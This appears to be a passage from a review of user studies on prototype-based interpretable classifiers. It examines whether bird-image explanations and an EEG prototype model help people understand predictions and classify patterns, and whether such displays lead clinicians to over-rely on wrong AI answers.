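Participants viewed the explanations more favourably than their scores would suggest, since the explanations hardly helped them spot errors. Across all the experiments, they rated their own understanding at about 3.8 after the task, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 "good", and at 3.5 once they saw how they had done. They also said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

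Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot tests. They left out most of ProtoPNet's technical detail, such as how it weights its similarity scores. For ProtoTree, participants made only the last two decisions on the path themselves. Davoodi and colleagues object that hiding the scores prevents people from following the model's reasoning. The criticism is fair, and trained users might have done better with the full explanations. But even the simplified ProtoPNet experiments took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as those with heatmaps.

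### Can people work out what the model predicted?

Davoodi and colleagues included the scores in their test. They showed participants the ten prototypes that were most active for a photograph, each with its class number and a confidence relative to the best match, and asked which class the model had chosen. Across 607 explanations, participants were right 85% to 96% of the time for four of the five models tested, but only 49% of the time for ProtoPool.

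Davoodi and colleagues don't give a chance level, which depends on how many classes appear in each explanation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if the ten prototypes belonged to two classes, and 10% of the time if each belonged to a different class. ProtoPool's shared prototypes each came with three class numbers, so an explanation could list up to 30 classes. ProtoPool's 49% is probably well above chance, but a user would still be wrong about half the time.

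The high scores for the other models are less impressive than they look, because participants could succeed without looking at the pictures. If six of the ten prototypes, including the three most confident, belong to species 12, the answer is almost certainly 12. The test shows that people can follow the final step when someone lays it out for them, but not that they can understand the prototypes themselves.

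The test also left out the hardest cases, because Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the ten prototypes alone gave the same answer as the model's full set. On birds, this was true of 12% of ProtoPool's predictions, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the share to only 39%. For most bird photographs, then, seeing ProtoPool's ten best matches would not have given a person enough information to work out its answer.

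### Reading brain recordings with a prototype model

Intensive care units use electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, to detect seizures and related patterns that can also harm patients. These patterns are hard to tell apart. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a prototype model could help people who are not EEG specialists to tell them apart.

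The model sorts recordings into six classes: seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". It has 45 prototypes, each a real recording. Every class has five, and each of the 15 pairs of classes has one that represents a pattern between the two.

Eight people completed the trial, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. Some had help in the first session and the others in the second. Guessing among the six classes would be correct about 17% of the time.

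With the model, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight people improved. They recognised about 65% of the seizures, up from 45%. They also spent longer on each recording, an average of 32 seconds compared with 25, so they didn't simply click through the model's suggestions.

The order of the sessions explains little of the gain. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the study, lists each person's scores. The five people who used the model in the second session gained 27 points on average, and the three who used it in the first gained 20. Practice would raise the first figure and lower the second by the same amount, so the gain without practice is about 23.5 points, halfway between them.

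### Did the prototype help, or only the answer?

When participants had the model's help, they saw the new recording, one similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six classes. No group saw the bar chart without the prototype, so the trial can't show whether the prototype itself helped.

Copying the model's answers could account for the whole gain. Suppose the model is right on 85% of the recordings, and a person who is right on 47% without help copies its answer on a random 63% of them. That person's accuracy would be 0.63 × 85% + 0.37 × 47%, or 71%, even if they never looked at a prototype. The 85% is an assumption, but Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and these are probably easier for the model too.

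Participants' comments suggest that the bar chart mattered, though there were too few comments to be sure. One participant wrote, "It is useful to have the probabilities", and another thought the model was weakest at finding comparable EEGs.

Kingery (2024) reports in the Duke University article *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives* that participants also did better than people who used a similar black-box model. But the black-box users were in an earlier study, so differences in the participants or the recordings could explain the result.

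A better trial would compare people's accuracy with no help, with the model's answer alone, and with the answer plus prototypes. If accuracy were 47%, 70% and 71%, the prototypes would have added one percentage point. The trial should also report results separately for cases where the model was wrong, because prototypes could make people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers.

All seven people who answered a survey felt they had become better at recognising the patterns after using the model, but the scores don't confirm this. The three people who used it in the first session scored 49% without it two weeks later, and the five who had not yet used it scored 46%. With so few people, a difference this small could easily be chance.

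### Do prototypes make people trust wrong answers?

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when that advice is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes over-reliance from trust, the willingness to rely on a system. Someone can over-rely on a model without trusting it much, for example to avoid responsibility for a decision.

Kim and colleagues found that people believed more than half of the wrong predictions that were explained with prototypes. They didn't test how many wrong predictions people would have believed without an explanation, so the prototypes may not have caused this.

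The EEG trial's average gain could hide some over-reliance on the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 15 recordings, and a person gets seven of them right without help but only two with it. The model has then caused five errors, even if the person's total score rises by 24. Pairs of participants in the trial also agreed on 62% of recordings with the model and 47% without it. Agreement could have risen because participants recognised the patterns better, or because they copied the model's answers, including wrong ones.

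Studies of other kinds of AI advice give reasons to worry about both parts of the EEG display. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested breast cancer advice on 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores made them trust the system more, rely on it too much and diagnose less accurately. A bar chart with one tall bar could have the same effect.

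Displayed evidence may have a similar effect to confidence scores. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians tended to defer to an answer when they judged that its citation supported it. A prototype is also evidence shown next to an answer. However, the analysis of when physicians resisted the advice covered only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally.

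A radiography study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), compared prototype-based explanations with explanations based on features of the image itself. Radiologists who saw the feature-based explanations became more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, than those who saw prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence. Being receptive helps only when the advice is right, so a less persuasive explanation might be safer with a less accurate model.

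The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people assessed medical images with AI help. The rate was 15.6% with the original labels on all 50 images, but 7.8% with new labels on the 27 unambiguous images. Because the set of images also changed, the new labels may explain only part of the drop. In all the remaining cases, participants had accepted an AI answer that missed a real abnormality. A prototype display might not help much with this kind of error, because it would show a normal image that resembles the patient's.

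Designers may be able to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept an answer. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 study in which users often followed wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to deliberate. Prototype models could encourage deliberation by showing evidence for rival classes. The full version of the EEG interface can show the nearest prototype from each of the three highest-scoring classes, but participants in the trial saw only one prototype.

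### How much of the model did people see?

The models in these studies have up to 2,000 prototypes, but participants saw at most ten per explanation.

| Study | Classes in the model | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, ProtoPNet | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Davoodi and colleagues, ProtoPNet | 7 to 200 | up to 2,000 | 10 |
| Davoodi and colleagues, ProtoPool on birds | 200 | 202 | 10 |
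| Song and colleagues | 71 | 994 | 1 |
| Barnett and colleagues | 6 | 45 | 1 |

The smallest model gave the best result for decisions, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that size was the reason. An experiment could test this by keeping the task the same and varying only the number of classes or prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues used datasets with 7, 196 and 200 classes but combined the results into one figure per model.

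Fewer prototypes don't necessarily make a model easier to understand. On the dataset with seven classes, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with one prototype per class, but the prototypes looked very little like the parts they matched. Davoodi and colleagues explain that an image only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the others to be classified correctly. If a photograph of a fox is at a distance of 8 from the fox prototype and 9 from the wolf prototype, the model gets it right even though neither match is close.

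None of these studies asked participants to audit a whole model. Auditing the EEG model would be realistic, since a specialist who spent two minutes on each of its 45 prototypes would finish in an hour and a half. Researchers could train several models, build a shortcut into some of them, and measure how often auditors find it. The compressed bird photographs that caused errors in ProtoPNet would make a hard test.

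Evidence about fuzzy classifiers is even more limited. The experts who compared emotion labels for Pereira and colleagues did not see the fingerprints, and Vasilakakis and Iakovidis have not yet tested their rules with clinicians. Researchers could adapt Davoodi and colleagues' last experiment by showing people the units that an input shares with each class and asking which class the model will choose. Most people would probably succeed by comparing the totals, even without knowing what the units meant. Fuzzy rules would allow a stricter test, in which people read the rules and then predict the class of a new case before seeing any scores.
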